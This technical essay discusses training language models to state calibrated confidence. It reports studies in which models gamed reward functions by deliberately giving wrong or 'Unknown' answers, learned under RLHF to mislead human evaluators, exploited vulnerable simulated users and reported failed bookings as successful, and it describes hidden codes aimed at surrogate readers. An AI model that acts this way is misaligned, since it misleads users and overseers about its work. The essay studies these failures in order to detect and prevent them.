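Raising the stated probability from 80% to 94% is right only for readers who halve the log-odds. Suppose half the audience does this and the other half takes numbers literally. For an answer with an 80% chance of being right, stating about 85% gives the best average log score. Literal readers then believe 85% and the others 70%, so neither group arrives at the correct 80%. The average score is −0.517, barely better than the −0.522 for stating 80%. If the model states 94% to everyone, a literal reader with a threshold of 0.9 accepts the answer and loses one point on average.

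A model could learn each person's habits and adjust the probability it gives each of them. Two colleagues who asked the same question would then get different probabilities for the same answer, and neither could use the other's.

An inflated number can also keep readers from learning to trust calibrated ones. Suppose the technician keeps a record of the model's answers. If the model gives a calibrated 80%, she discounts it to 67%, but her record shows that these answers are right 80% of the time, which gives her a reason to stop discounting. If the model gives an inflated 94%, she discounts it to 80%, which matches her record. Her estimate is right, but she keeps discounting because she never discovers that calibrated numbers would need no discount.

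She may instead compare her record with the stated numbers, conclude that the model exaggerates, and halve the log-odds a second time. This is an easy mistake to make, but her first discount was already enough. The model would then have to state 99.6% to leave her at 80%, or 99.998% if she halved them once more. If it stated whole percentages, answers with an 80% chance and a 90% chance of being correct would both appear as 100%.

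Nobody knows which of these responses is common. Vodrahalli and colleagues assumed that people don't change how they use advice. Their participants never learned whether individual answers were right, so they had little basis for changing how they used it. The researchers acknowledge that the adjusted advice "can mislead the user" and don't recommend the method for practical use.

The statement may also reach other readers, with nothing to show that it was meant for the technician. She may copy "94% sure" into a work order, where her supervisor takes it literally, or another program may read the number and act on it. The technician may also combine the number with her own evidence. If a second, independent clue favours the part by 2 to 1, a literal reader correctly moves from 80% to 89%, but one who starts from the inflated 94% arrives at 97%.

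These are strong reasons to judge numbers by the literal standard. They apply less to length and tone, which are neither true nor false, so a developer can reasonably judge those by what readers come to believe. Cutting the hundred words of confident detail corrects a reader's belief without making any statement false.

### Helping the reader instead

A developer can also leave the number unchanged and help people use it. If the technician has entered her costs, the model's answer can include both its 90% confidence and a note that ordering is worthwhile for her above 80%. She then has a reason to order even if percentages mean little to her, and the number remains correct for her supervisor. The display could also show how often past answers with the same stated confidence were right, so that she can see whether she is right to discount the number.

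Teaching people to handle probabilities is harder. According to *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration*, most successful training has combined expert instruction with personal feedback. It often takes several sessions, and measuring one person's miscalibration can take 100 or more judgements. Telling people only whether they were right has not improved their calibration, so the technician's record might not correct her discounting. The cautious display is therefore attractive as a form of teaching that takes little effort, provided that its label truthfully describes what the numbers mean.

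Another approach is to direct people to the claims most worth checking. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) built an interface that marks doubtful claims in a long answer, ranks them, explains what might be wrong with each and suggests how to check it. They compared it with a simpler display that labelled each sentence as having low, medium or high support. Both used the same method to estimate support from the model's internal signals, so they differed mainly in how they used the estimates.

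Eighteen participants prepared a different AI-written text for a teammate with each display, and had to make exactly five checks each time. On average, they used 1.75 of the five checks on claims that contained no error with the simple labels, and 0.13 with U-Lens. They finished in 22 minutes with U-Lens and 29 with the labels. Their verdicts on the claims they checked were right 72.5% of the time with U-Lens and 62.5% with the labels, but this difference was not statistically significant.

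However, six participants worried that focusing on the marked claims broke up their reading or narrowed their attention, and one admitted to not reading the unmarked parts very carefully. Errors that the system failed to mark could therefore become harder to catch. Villavicencio and colleagues found that people given a detailed display chose to check less. Because the U-Lens study fixed the number of checks, it did not test whether U-Lens would encourage or discourage checking among people free to skip it.

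## Can a model earn more by answering wrongly on purpose?

A model can also give a deliberately bad answer with an accurate confidence, rather than an honest answer with an inflated one. Suppose the technician asks about a rare part, and the model's best guess, seal A, has a 30% chance of being right. If the model names seal A and states 30%, its expected Brier reward is −0.3 · 0.7, or −0.21. If it names a part for a different machine and states 0%, its reward is 0, the maximum, because the answer is certain to be wrong and the stated confidence is exactly right.

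The doctor's model exploited the same weakness when it steered him towards the treatment whose result was easier to predict, but it needed him to act on its advice. Here the scored event is whether the model's own answer is right, and the model can make sure it's wrong. ECE and Brier error would both be zero, so neither would reveal the problem. The technician would lose a useful lead, since an honest 30% guess at least tells her which seal to check first.

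Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, produced this failure in a real model. They took a 7-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 that had already learned to answer questions through reinforcement learning, and trained it further on the Brier score alone. It ended up giving empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, and its accuracy, Brier error and ECE were all zero. "On purpose" is shorthand here, because rewarding such answers makes them more likely whether or not the model has worked out why they score well.

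### A point for being right

RLCR addresses this problem by adding a point for a right answer to the Brier penalty. The model writes its reasoning, its answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and finally its confidence.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5 separately on two sets of questions. One set had 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs. A third of the questions came with both of the paragraphs needed to answer them, a third with one and a third with neither. The other set had 15,000 mathematics problems from Big-Math. The table compares RLCR with training on correctness alone. "Other subjects" averages the results on question sets unlike the training data.

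| Training set | Reward | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy, other subjects | ECE, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | no training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| | correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Big-Math | no training | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| | correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

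RLCR barely reduced accuracy on the subjects used in training. The 0.9-point gap on HotpotQA could be due to chance in a test of 1,000 questions. The HotpotQA model also did more than learn to state its average accuracy, because its AUROC was 0.69, compared with 0.50 after training on correctness alone. Calibration improved much less on other subjects, and confidence scores with an ECE of 0.21 or 0.25 would still badly mislead the technician.

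A fall in accuracy does not prove that a model is failing on purpose. In one variant of RLCR, Damani and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 500 examples with better-written analyses of uncertainty before RLCR training on mathematics. Its accuracy on other subjects fell to 43.8%. They read its outputs and found that it often reached the right answer in its reasoning, then wrote an unrelated number as its final answer. This was mostly a habit from mathematics training, though it looks like sabotage. Telling the model not to put arbitrary numbers in the answer raised accuracy to 49.8%.

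### When trying pays

The size of the point for correctness matters. Suppose a trainer multiplies the Brier penalty by a weight k, so that the reward is z − k(c − z)². A model that answers as well as it can, has a chance p of being right and honestly states c = p has an expected reward of

p − k · p(1 − p).

With a weight of 1, the expected reward is p − p + p² = p². This rises as p goes from 0 to 1, so an answer that is more likely to be right always earns more, and even a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns more than an answer that is certain to be wrong. With a weight of 2, the expected reward is p − 2p + 2p² = p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is between 0 and 0.5. An answer that is certain to be wrong, given with a stated confidence of 0, still earns 0, so the model earns more by answering wrongly on purpose whenever its best answer has less than an even chance of being right.

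For the technician's rare part, an honest 30% guess has an expected reward of 0.09 with a weight of 1 and −0.12 with a weight of 2.

Tan and colleagues set out three conditions for a reward that a model can't exploit by answering wrongly on purpose. The reward is f(c) when the answer is right and g(c) when it is wrong, where c is the model's stated confidence.

- **Interpretability:** f(c) rises with confidence and g(c) falls.
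- **Proper scoring:** for an answer with a chance p of being right, the expected reward, p · f(c) + (1 − p) · g(c), is highest at c = p.
- **Best effort:** the expected reward of an honest model, p · f(p) + (1 − p) · g(p), rises with p.

The first condition follows from the second, so only the last two need checking. Best effort maximizes the reward as long as a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one with the same confidence. If the chance of being right rises by one percentage point, one answer in a hundred changes from wrong to right, and its reward changes by f(p) − g(p). The stated confidence also rises slightly, but this barely affects the reward because the confidence was already at its best value. Since f rises and g falls as confidence increases, the gap is smallest at a confidence of 0, and that is the only point to check.

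A wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns 0 in every row of the next table. The middle columns give the expected reward of an honest model with a 30% or 70% chance of being right.

| Reward | Right answer stated at 0% | Honest, 30% chance | Honest, 70% chance | Failing pays when the chance is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | never |
| Brier only | −1 | −0.21 | −0.21 | 100% |
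| Correctness plus Brier, weight 1 (RLCR) | 0 | 0.09 | 0.49 | never |
| Correctness plus Brier, weight 2 | −1 | −0.12 | 0.28 | 50% |
| Correctness plus log score, weight 1 | no lower limit | −0.31 | 0.09 | 65% |
| BAS | 0 | 0.05 | 0.34 | never |

BAS passes because it averages the payoffs of users who accept or decline the model's answer. When the model states 0%, everyone declines, so right and wrong answers both earn nothing. An honest model does at least as well, because each user accepts only when it is worthwhile. Tan and colleagues prove that any such average passes, and that every reward that passes is such an average plus constants that favour right answers at least as much as wrong ones.

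The plain Brier score is flawed because it penalizes right answers. It equals the RLCR reward, which amounts to a payoff for users, minus one point for every right answer. This penalty doesn't change the best confidence to state, so properness alone doesn't rule it out.

Some of the decision-based rewards in earlier sections also let a model earn more by answering wrongly on purpose. LACIE ranks a wrong answer that the listener rejects above a right answer that the listener rejects. With the illustrative values, an answer that is sure to be wrong, and hedged so that the listener rejects it, earns 1, while an honest attempt earns less unless it is sure to be right. LACIE trains on fixed pairs, so the model has little chance to discover this. The reward that Band and colleagues use avoids the problem because it depends on how much probability the reader gives the right answer, and naming a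 wrong one can't raise that. The explicit confidence targets that He and colleagues train with also avoid it, since a wrong answer never earns more than an abstention.

### Models that gave up

Damani and colleagues first tested the loophole in the log score with an artificial task. The model saw up to five draws from five options with unknown probabilities and had to predict the next draw. It could also give an invalid answer with a confidence of 0. With the log score plus a point for correctness, it chose the invalid answer almost every time and its accuracy was zero. With RLCR, it predicted 34.4% of draws correctly and had an ECE of 0.02.

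On HotpotQA, however, accuracy with the same log reward was only slightly lower than with RLCR (59.5% versus 62.1%), and Damani and colleagues saw no sign that the model was failing deliberately. They suggest that the effect depends on the data and the size of the model. Their main test may also have missed some deliberate failures, because every question came with both relevant paragraphs, and the incentive to answer wrongly is strongest when paragraphs are missing.

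Tan and colleagues found clearer cases with a smaller Qwen2.5 model, which has 3 billion parameters. They trained it on two sets of mathematics problems, on HotpotQA, and on a modified HotpotQA with two of each question's sources removed at random. Each cell gives the percentage accuracy on easy, medium and hard questions. All the unmodified HotpotQA questions are classed as hard.

| Reward | BigMath | DeepMath | Modified HotpotQA | HotpotQA |
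|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 95 / 75 / 32 | 53 / 39 / 42 | 63 / 43 / 21 | 66 |
| Brier only | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 |
| Correctness plus Brier, weight 1 | 95 / 75 / 31 | 51 / 38 / 40 | 63 / 42 / 20 | 65 |
| Correctness plus Brier, weight 2 | 95 / 75 / 32 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 53 / 23 / 10 | 65 |
| Correctness plus log score, weight 1 | 94 / 70 / 27 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 20 / 6 / 2 | 65 |
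| BAS | 95 / 75 / 32 | 33 / 23 / 29 | 61 / 40 / 19 | 64 |

On modified HotpotQA, doubling the weight of the Brier penalty reduced the number of correct answers by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. This is consistent with the model giving up on the questions it is least likely to get right. Late in training, models sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The log reward did more damage, in line with its higher break-even point of 65%.

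Both rewards reduced accuracy to zero on DeepMath, where the model had only about a 50% chance of answering even easy questions correctly. They barely reduced it on ordinary HotpotQA, where two thirds of the answers were right.

BigMath fits less well. The model solved only 32% of the hard problems, so a weight of 2 should have favoured giving up on many of them, yet accuracy didn't fall. The model may have been unable to tell which problems were hard, or it may rarely have tried giving up during training. Tan and colleagues don't settle exactly when the failure occurs.

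A developer could easily overlook selective failure, because overall accuracy can still rise when a model stops trying on hard questions if training improves its answers to easy ones. The safest check is to compare its accuracy at each difficulty level with that of a model trained on correctness alone.

For some uses, a developer may prefer an "Unknown" with a confidence of 0 to a speculative answer. Tan and colleagues show how to adjust the constants in a safe reward so that a model answers "Unknown" below some level of confidence. But someone should choose that level deliberately, because if the technician wants a lead to check, a reward that trains the model to withhold every answer below 50% confidence removes the guesses she asked for.

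### Limiting the stated confidence

The log score fails the test because its penalty for a right answer grows without limit as the stated confidence approaches 0. Clipping, which keeps the confidence within a fixed range, makes the penalty finite. In their experiments, Tan and colleagues had the model choose from 101 confidence values, the lowest about 0.5%. At that value, the log score for a right answer is 5.3 points lower than for a wrong one, so a one-point bonus for correctness is far too small to offset the difference.

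Clipping works only if the bonus for a correct answer is large enough relative to the log score. Tan and colleagues kept the bonus at one point and reduced the weight of the log score to about 0.19, which is equivalent to raising the bonus to about 5.3 points. Accuracy then stayed close to that of training on correctness alone on all four sets of questions, including 53%, 41% and 43% on DeepMath.

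### How the shape of the reward tilts confidence

Many rewards pass the test, but they differ in how they penalize honest mistakes about confidence. Tan and colleagues arrange them in a series from light to heavy penalties for overconfidence, which the earlier section on users' payoffs introduced. The table shows how much expected reward a model loses when its answer has a 70% chance of being right and it states a confidence 20 points too high or too low. The two rewards with a 4 in their names are intermediate ones from the series.

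| Reward | Loss from stating 90% | Loss from stating 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0 | 0 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.018 | 0.024 |
| Correctness plus Brier, weight 1 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Underconfidence-4 | 0.081 | 0.049 |
| BAS | 0.130 | 0.047 |

Rows higher in the table give more weight to users who accept almost any answer, until only correctness matters. Models tend towards the error that is penalized less, as noted earlier, but this tendency is only relative. On BigMath, the models trained with the Brier term and with BAS were both well calibrated, while the model trained on correctness alone was heavily overconfident.

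The heavy penalties may also lower accuracy. On DeepMath, BAS reduced accuracy on easy questions from 53% to 33%, even though it passes the test. One possible reason is that the test assumes a model already states its confidence honestly. Suppose that early in training a model states 90% confidence on problems it has a 40% chance of solving. Its expected reward is then −0.09 under RLCR and −0.48 under BAS, so giving up with a confidence of 0 beats trying under both rewards, by a much wider margin under BAS. The model would earn even more by trying and stating 40%, but it may learn to give up first because that is easier.

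### Keeping the confidence reward away from the answer

A trainer can instead apply the confidence reward only to the words that express confidence, not to the words that give the answer, so a wrong answer isn't rewarded for being predictable. *Rewarding Doubt* (Stangel, Bani-Harouni and colleagues, 2025) trains a model's stated confidence with a clipped log score. Tan and colleagues say it treats accuracy as secondary. Clipping alone doesn't remove the incentive to answer wrongly, but according to Damani and colleagues, the paper also shows that restricting the reward to the confidence text can preserve accuracy.

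Damani and colleagues tried this with the Brier score, starting from their model trained on correctness. Accuracy had collapsed to zero when they rewarded the whole response, but this time it stayed at 62.0%, with an ECE of 0.08. However, the AUROC was only 0.53 and the Brier error was 0.24, about what a model would get by stating 62% confidence every time. The model had learned something close to model A's constant confidence. RLCR's Brier error was lower, at 0.21.

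The comparison somewhat favors RLCR over separation, because RLCR started from the untrained model. Damani and colleagues suspect that a model already trained on correctness produces less varied outputs and so has less to learn from. They also suggest that learning to answer and learning to judge the answer may help each other.

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) also aims to separate the two. According to Tan and colleagues, its confidence reward is the negative of the distance between the stated confidence and a smoothed measure of accuracy, which is not a proper score. The smoothing affects which stated confidence earns the most. If the measure were 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a model with a 70% chance of being right would do best by stating 100%, as with the linear rule in the first section. If the measure were a reliable estimate of the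 model's success rate on that question, stating 70% would be best.

Training answers and confidence separately therefore allows more freedom in choosing the confidence reward. Even the plain log score doesn't encourage deliberately wrong answers when it is used only to train confidence. RLCR needs the right balance between its two reward terms, but it can train a model to answer and to state its confidence at the same time.

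### What the guarantee assumes

The proofs concern answers that a grader marks right, and the grader can be mistaken. Suppose the technician's model can either name a seal, with a 60% chance of being correct, or write a vague answer that a careless grader accepts 95% of the time. Under RLCR, the honest answer has an expected reward of 0.36 and the vague one 0.90. The model would also learn to state 95% confidence in the vague answer, which is the chance that the grader accepts it rather than the chance that it identifies the correct seal. Damani and colleagues kept only mathematics problems with numerical answers because errors in automatic grading could make training unstable. Tan and colleagues warn that such errors can also bias the confidence a model learns.

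The guarantee also covers only single answers that are wholly right or wholly wrong. Tan and colleagues note that it isn't obvious what a model should do when the evidence supplied doesn't answer the question. It could state with full confidence that there is not enough information, or guess with a confidence near 0. Which response earns more depends on the grader's answer key.

Finally, the reward depends on the answer and the number, not on what a person believes after reading the whole response. RLCR models write an analysis of their uncertainty before the number, which seems to help them, since ECE on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09 when Damani and colleagues told the trained model to skip the analysis. But the reward doesn't depend on whether the analysis is true or useful to a reader. On mathematics problems, the analysis remained generic and often didn't refer to any particular step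 of the solution, so the technician could read it closely and still not know what to check.

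## Can a model learn to win readers over instead of informing them, and how would one tell?

A reward based on what a person believes after reading has its own weakness, because a text can change her mind without informing her. Trainers can reward accurate belief by scoring the reader's forecast against the facts, as Band and colleagues do. But they can also reward acceptance (the reader acts on the answer) or approval (she rates it highly).

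Suppose the model names the wrong seal with complete certainty. The technician becomes 95% confident, orders it and gives the conversation five stars. Her forecast gets a log score of −3.0, but a reward based on acceptance or approval would be at its maximum. If the model had described its answer as a guess and left her 30% confident, the log score would have been −0.36, but she would have used the manual and perhaps given three stars.

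LACIE does not reward a wrong answer for being accepted, although it did teach an authoritative tone. Ordinary training on human ratings has no such check. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that raters mark down responses that admit uncertainty, so the training favours confident assertion. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues cite earlier research in which models became less well calibrated after training on human feedback, which the researchers attributed to ratings that penalize hedging.

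### Calibrated and still misleading

A model could pass a calibration test and still win acceptance it doesn't deserve. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows how this can happen with the example of a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who convicts when she thinks guilt is at least 50% likely. In the example, 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor can't lie about what an investigation finds, but he can choose how to investigate. His best investigation points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three sevenths of the innocent ones. The judge then convicts 60% of defendants, although she knows that 70% are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

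Suppose a model's answers are right 30% of the time, and it can distinguish the right ones from the wrong ones. Its user gains 1 from a right answer and loses 1 from a wrong one, so she accepts an answer if it has at least a 50% chance of being right. Out of 100 answers, the model calls all 30 right ones and 30 of the 70 wrong ones "likely", and calls the other 40 "certainly wrong". Half of the "likely" answers are right, so the word is perfectly calibrated if the user takes it to mean 50%.

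| What the model does | ECE | AUROC | Answers accepted | User's gain per 100 questions | Brier error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| states which answers are right | 0 | 1.00 | 30% | 30 | 0 |
| calls some wrong answers "likely" | 0 | 0.79 | 60% | 0 | 0.15 |
| states 30% every time | 0 | 0.50 | 0% | 0 | 0.21 |

The user gains nothing from the second model, since she would do equally well by ignoring it. This holds beyond the example. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that, under the best persuasion strategy, a reader who is left uncertain is effectively indifferent between two actions. Being more cautious protects a reader only partly. For the technician, who accepts at 80%, the model could call 37.5% of its answers "likely" instead of 60%. Of every 100 answers, 30 would save her a day each and 7.5 would lose her four days each, so she would still gain nothing overall.

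The prosecutor has to commit to his method before he sees the result, and the judge has to know the method. A trained model roughly meets the first condition, because training fixes how it writes before anyone asks a question. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2024) replaces both conditions with a calibration test. The reader knows nothing about the forecaster's strategy, but she checks past forecasts against what happened and stops following them if they fail the test. If failing hurts the forecaster enough, he can pass the test and still do as well as the prosecutor in the long run.

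The test rules out exaggeration. In Jain and Perchet's example, the chance of rain is 80% after a wet day and 20% after a dry one, so forecasts of 100% and 0% fail. But vaguer forecasts pass as well as the truthful ones. A forecaster can group two wet-day cases with each dry-day case and state 60% for all three, since (0.8 + 0.8 + 0.2)/3 is 0.6, and group two dry-day cases with each wet-day case and state 40%. Jain and Perchet apply the result to a financial platform that benefits both from precise forecasts and from the time users spend on it, and find that vague forecasts can be the most profitable.

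Real tests also have to tolerate some error. *Persuasive Calibration* (2025) studies a designer who maximizes her own payoff while keeping ECE within a fixed limit, and a user who trusts the forecasts. In the example above, a limit of 0.05 would let the model call 70% of its answers "likely" instead of 60%, even though only 43% of the answers labeled "likely" would be right.

Rewarding the model for the accuracy of the reader's forecasts removes the incentive to blend right and wrong answers, which the calibration test leaves in place. Suppose half the answers are right. If the model tells the reader which ones, she accepts only those, and the log score of her forecasts is 0. If it labels them all "50%", she accepts every answer, but the log score falls to −0.69. A reward for acceptance therefore favours blending, while a reward for accurate forecasts penalizes it. Kamenica and Gentzkow show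 more generally that full disclosure is best for the sender when the sender's payoff is a convex function of the reader's belief, because mixing two beliefs then never gives a higher payoff than keeping them apart. The expected value of a proper score is convex in the reader's belief, and so is the payoff of a reader who acts on her forecast, so rewarding the model for her actual benefit doesn't favour blending either.

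### What training on people's judgements has done

The theory assumes a rational reader, but real readers make mistakes, and training a model can lead them to make more. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tests this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of training on human judgements. It distinguishes between whether an output is correct, whether a person judges it correct, and the automatic reward that approximates human judgements during training.

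In one task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word pieces), chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. The team trained one version on a reward that imitated people's judgements of such arguments, and another on a reward learned from users' preferences between chatbots. In a second task, a coding model wrote programs and was rewarded when they passed two simple tests like those that evaluators write.

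They then recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students, who judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. Readers could consult the passage and had three minutes per answer, while programmers had ten minutes per program. Correct judgements earned more money. The last column covers only cases where both versions of the model were wrong.

| Task and training reward | Rise in outputs judged correct | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs judged correct |
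|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models barely became more accurate. In the first row, evaluators were wrong more often than if they had tossed a coin. Readers used their full three minutes in both conditions, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so laziness doesn't explain the errors. When Wen and colleagues trained on correctness instead, accuracy improved, and the model's wrong answers misled people far less often. This is good evidence that the reward was responsible, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

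In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) rewarded models directly for approval, using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. They started with a safety-trained, 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and used four settings, including conversations about personal problems and help with bookings. Within a few rounds of training, the model was encouraging harmful habits and reporting failed bookings as successful. Larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family behaved similarly.

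At first, harmful replies could earn high ratings from every simulated user. In the conversations about personal problems, the team then cut the share of such users to 2%. The model learned to recognize them from their descriptions and exploit them, while treating the others appropriately. No real people took part, but the experiment shows that a small group can be enough to teach a model to exploit it. It is also more plausible that some users would give such ratings than that most would.

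*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring expressed uncertainty. It used the shopping chatbots trained on customers' immediate ratings in the work on hindsight feedback, and varied the information the chatbot had about the cheapest product. The chatbot's list showed that the product had the feature the customer wanted, showed that it lacked the feature, or didn't specify, with 1,200 scenarios of each kind. Another model classified the chatbot's claims. The table gives the results for Llama 3.

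| Chatbot's information | Claimed the feature was present | Admitted it was unknown |
|---|---|---|
| present | 87.5% → 97.8% | 8.8% → 1.0% |
| not specified | 20.9% → 84.5% | 62.3% → 9.7% |
| absent | 11.8% → 67.9% | 26.3% → 6.3% |

When the chatbot lacked the information, the share of its replies that acknowledged this fell from nearly two thirds to a tenth. Liang and colleagues also estimated its internal beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers. They conclude that its claims had stopped depending on those beliefs, not that it had become confused about the products.

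The index 1 − |r| measures how weakly a model's claims depend on its beliefs, where r is the correlation between the model's belief that a statement is true and its claim that it is. The index is 0 when claims follow beliefs exactly and 1 when the two are unrelated. It rose by 0.285 after training. The sign of the correlation was also checked, because a model that always claimed the opposite of what it believed would score 0 too.

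Vague qualifiers such as "may" and "some" became 26.8% more common during the same training, so an evaluator who only counted hedges might have concluded that the chatbot had become more modest. The increase is less certain than the finding in the table, because people disagreed considerably about which replies contained such language.

These studies trained models to produce answers, arguments, programs and sales advice, not to express uncertainty, so they bear on decision-based confidence training only by analogy. The analogy is strongest for rewards based on acceptance or ratings. It is weaker for a proper score of the reader's forecast, which already penalizes a model for making someone sure of a falsehood. Tan and colleagues did train stated confidence in 2026 and found that models exploited the reward, but they did so by deliberately answering wrongly, with no reader to persuade. Wen,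 Williams and Liang trained only models from 2023 and 2024, which are small by current standards.

### Over-optimising a surrogate reader

A proper score protects against these failures only if the forecast it scores resembles a real person's. During training, a surrogate reader makes the forecast, and it may respond to cues that people ignore.

Suppose the technician's model is 90% sure of half its answers and 60% sure of the rest. The surrogate has learned to give higher probabilities to paragraphs that mention a catalogue year. The model learns to mention a year when it is 90% sure and leave it out when it is 60% sure, a private code that only the surrogate has learned. The surrogate's forecasts then match the model's confidence exactly, with an average log score of −0.50. People ignore the year and give every answer 75%, which scores −0.56. Their forecasts are still calibrated, because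 75% of the answers are right, but the technician never orders and so loses half a day on each of the 90% answers.

A model rewarded for acceptance would use a cruder strategy and mention a year in every paragraph, because the surrogate would then accept more paragraphs, whether they were right or wrong.

The reward can also be misleading if the surrogate can predict the answer without the text. It may give the pump's correct seal a high probability even when the text is useless, so the model gets a good score without informing anyone. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues hid the answer from their listener partly for this reason.

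A more human surrogate would remove the private code, but it would not fix everything, because people have weaknesses of their own, such as trusting longer explanations more. A surrogate that copies people faithfully will copy these weaknesses, and a model trained on it will learn to exploit them. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, the two-test reward had a correlation of 0.59 with a person's judgement, almost as high as the 0.63 between two people, but a model trained on that reward became better at misleading human evaluators. A developer therefore has to check whether people should respond as they do, as well as whether the surrogate matches them.

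### How one would tell

A private code between the model and the surrogate reader should stop working with readers not used in training. If the surrogate's forecasts improve during training and a different reader's forecasts don't, the model has probably learned the surrogate's habits. If both readers' forecasts improve, that is much weaker evidence that the model is informing them, because different readers may share the same weaknesses.

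Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to move a simulated reader towards a given claim. The reward depended only on the reader's final position, whether or not the claim was true. The model also became more persuasive with reader models it hadn't trained against. An evaluator who measured only how far those readers moved would have seen this as evidence that the skill was genuine. The evaluator has to check whether the new readers' forecasts become more accurate.

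**Trials with people who have something at stake** most closely resemble real decisions. Participants who lose nothing by accepting a wrong answer may not bother to doubt it. Wen and colleagues paid readers $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for a wrong one, and the trained models still misled them. An incentive to be careful therefore doesn't make people hard to fool, but it does make the result more believable.

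A trial can easily miss harm to a minority. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a trial with five participants, like LACIE's, has a 90% chance of including none of them. A trial with 100 would include about two. If a model made each of those two people lose four days and treated everyone else well, the average would fall by only 0.08 days, well within the noise. Williams and colleagues found that standard benchmarks can miss such harm too. Training often had no effect on scores for flattery and toxicity even when every simulated user was exploitable, and when only 2% were, the scores were no different from the original model's.

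A trial that ends when the participant makes her choice also misses what she learns later, which was the flaw in immediate customer ratings.

An evaluator can also **compute payoffs at many thresholds**. A model that has learned to win over users who accept at 50% will serve others badly. If the model calls some wrong answers "likely", the technician gains nothing because she accepts no answers, although a fully informative model would gain her 30 days per 100 questions. A bolder user with a threshold of 25% gains 20 points instead of 30. To see either shortfall, the evaluator needs to know that 30 was possible. A model that couldn't tell those wrong answers from the right ones would produce the same payoffs, so this test detects poor information but doesn't show whether the model withheld better information.

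An evaluator can separate the effects of style and content by rewording the answer. They keep the claims, the evidence and any stated probability, rewrite everything else in a plain style of fixed length, and ask two groups of people for forecasts, with each group reading one version. Suppose readers of the original are 90% confident and readers of the plain version are 70% confident. The style has added 20 points, but that doesn't show manipulation, because an assured tone can be informative if the model uses it only when it is right. The evaluator therefore has to compare the versions separately for right and wrong answers.

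| Effect of the original style on readers' confidence | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| informs them | +20 points | −20 points |
| wins them over | +20 points | +20 points |

The evaluator must also check that the rewriting hasn't changed "probably" to "possibly". Even a perfect rewrite can't expose a misleading choice of facts, since the same facts appear in both versions. This gap is serious because, in Liang and colleagues' shopping task, true but misleading statements did more harm after training than the other three kinds of language measured. Each reply containing them was associated with a drop of 0.89 in the customer's benefit, on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.49 before training.

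To find out whether a model is withholding information, one has to compare its expressed confidence with its internal confidence. The model in the persuasion example expresses 50% confidence in the 60 answers it labels "likely", but its internal confidence in each is either 0% or 100%, so the average gap over all 100 answers is 30 points. A model whose internal confidence in those 60 answers is 50% has no gap. ECE is zero for both models, so it can't distinguish them.

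Researchers call this property faithfulness. *MetaFaith* (2025) tries to improve it through prompts. One prompt promises the model a reward for matching its wording to its internal confidence, whether or not its answer is right. Another asks it to imagine being shy, which could make it hedge more overall without hedging where its confidence is low. An evaluator should therefore check the gap between expressed and internal confidence for each answer, not just whether average expressed confidence has fallen. A correlation like the one in Liang and colleagues' index isn't enough by itself. If a model's beliefs all fell between 0% and 80% and it overstated each by 20 points, the correlation would be perfect even though the model exaggerated every time.

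A model can faithfully report its internal confidence and still be inaccurate, because that confidence may be too high. The measure of internal confidence can also be wrong. Wen and colleagues cite earlier research in which a probe detected a deliberately planted fault in a coding model almost perfectly (AUROC 99.3%). A similar probe did little better than chance on their own model, which had learned to mislead people through ordinary training. Asking the model to reason first is no more reliable. In Williams and colleagues' experiments, the reasoning almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being.

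### Defences

Band and colleagues' training already penalizes the model for moving away from the starting model, but the penalty still allows large changes. Suppose some phrase leads the surrogate to fall back on its own knowledge, which triples the probability it assigns to the right answer and so adds 1.10 to the log score. At the penalty strength Band and colleagues used, the model could make that phrase up to about 59,000 times as likely before the penalty cancelled the gain. A stronger penalty would prevent this, but it would also stop the model from learning useful new ways to express doubt, because the penalty depends only on how unusual a text is.

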